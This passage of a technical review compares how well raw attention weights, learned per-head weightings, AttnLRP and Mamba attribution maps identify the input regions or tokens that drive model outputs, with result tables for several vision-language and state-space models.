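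The method again had higher recall than FlashTrace wherever evidence was marked. On HotpotQA, it ranked every supporting fact within the budget for 95.8% of questions, compared with 58.3% for FlashTrace. Its lead averaged 14 percentage points over the four variable-tracking tasks, compared with 11 on Qwen3-8B. The gap between those leads is small, and the two models differ in more than their attention, so this is only weak evidence that following the memory updates matters more in a hybrid.

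### How far the weights alone get

The strongest case for attention weights comes from *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026). They studied softmax models that reason about images in long written traces. They divided each image into regions, such as objects or blocks of text, then hid random sets of regions by cutting the model's attention to them and measured how the probability of the text the model generated changed.

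For each head, the researchers took the average attention weight from a stretch of text to a region. They learned a coefficient for each head so that the weighted sum of these averages predicted the effects of hiding regions. Training used 2,000 examples with 32 random sets each. The table shows how well each method predicted the effects in two models, and how much the log-probability fell when the researchers removed the five top-ranked regions.

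| Method | Qwen3-VL-8B, prediction | Fall | GLM-4.1V-9B, prediction | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Attention averaged over all heads | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Attention with learned head weights | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.98 |

Random scores do better than zero, presumably because hiding more regions generally does more damage, whichever regions they are. Averaged attention does only a little better than random scores. The learned combination matches AttnLRP and takes about a hundredth of the time on Qwen3-VL-8B.

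The weights evidently contain enough information to rank regions, but a plot of them doesn't show which heads to trust. The estimator learned this from thousands of interventions. The learned numbers probably stand in for what each head's values and the later layers typically do. The estimator also had an advantage in the test because it was trained on the same kind of effect the test measures. It also ranks whole regions, which is easier than ranking single tokens.

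No comparable result exists in these tests for models without softmax, but the Mamba table allows a rough comparison. Subtracting the first masking column from the second gives a measure of how well each map separates important pixels from unimportant ones:

| Model and map | Raw attention | Class-specific |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 20.1 | 32.7 |
| Mamba, recurrence only | 16.8 | 23.0 |
| Mamba, full layer | 34.4 | 40.0 |

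With the map held fixed, class-specific attribution adds almost 13 points in the transformer but only about 6 in Mamba. The gap looks narrower without softmax only when Mamba's map includes more than the recurrence weights, which are the closer counterpart of softmax weights. Used alone, those weights score 23 points below the best Mamba result. Adding the gate, convolution and activation to the map closes most of that difference without using gradients.

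Without softmax, then, the gap is wider if "the weights" means the recurrence's weights, and narrower if it means a map of the whole layer. Even the second conclusion is uncertain, because Mamba-Attribution averages over channels before multiplying and may understate what gradients can add. The size of the gap in hybrids is still unknown, because the tests on Qwen3.5-9B include neither raw softmax attention nor the effective maps of its Gated DeltaNet layers.
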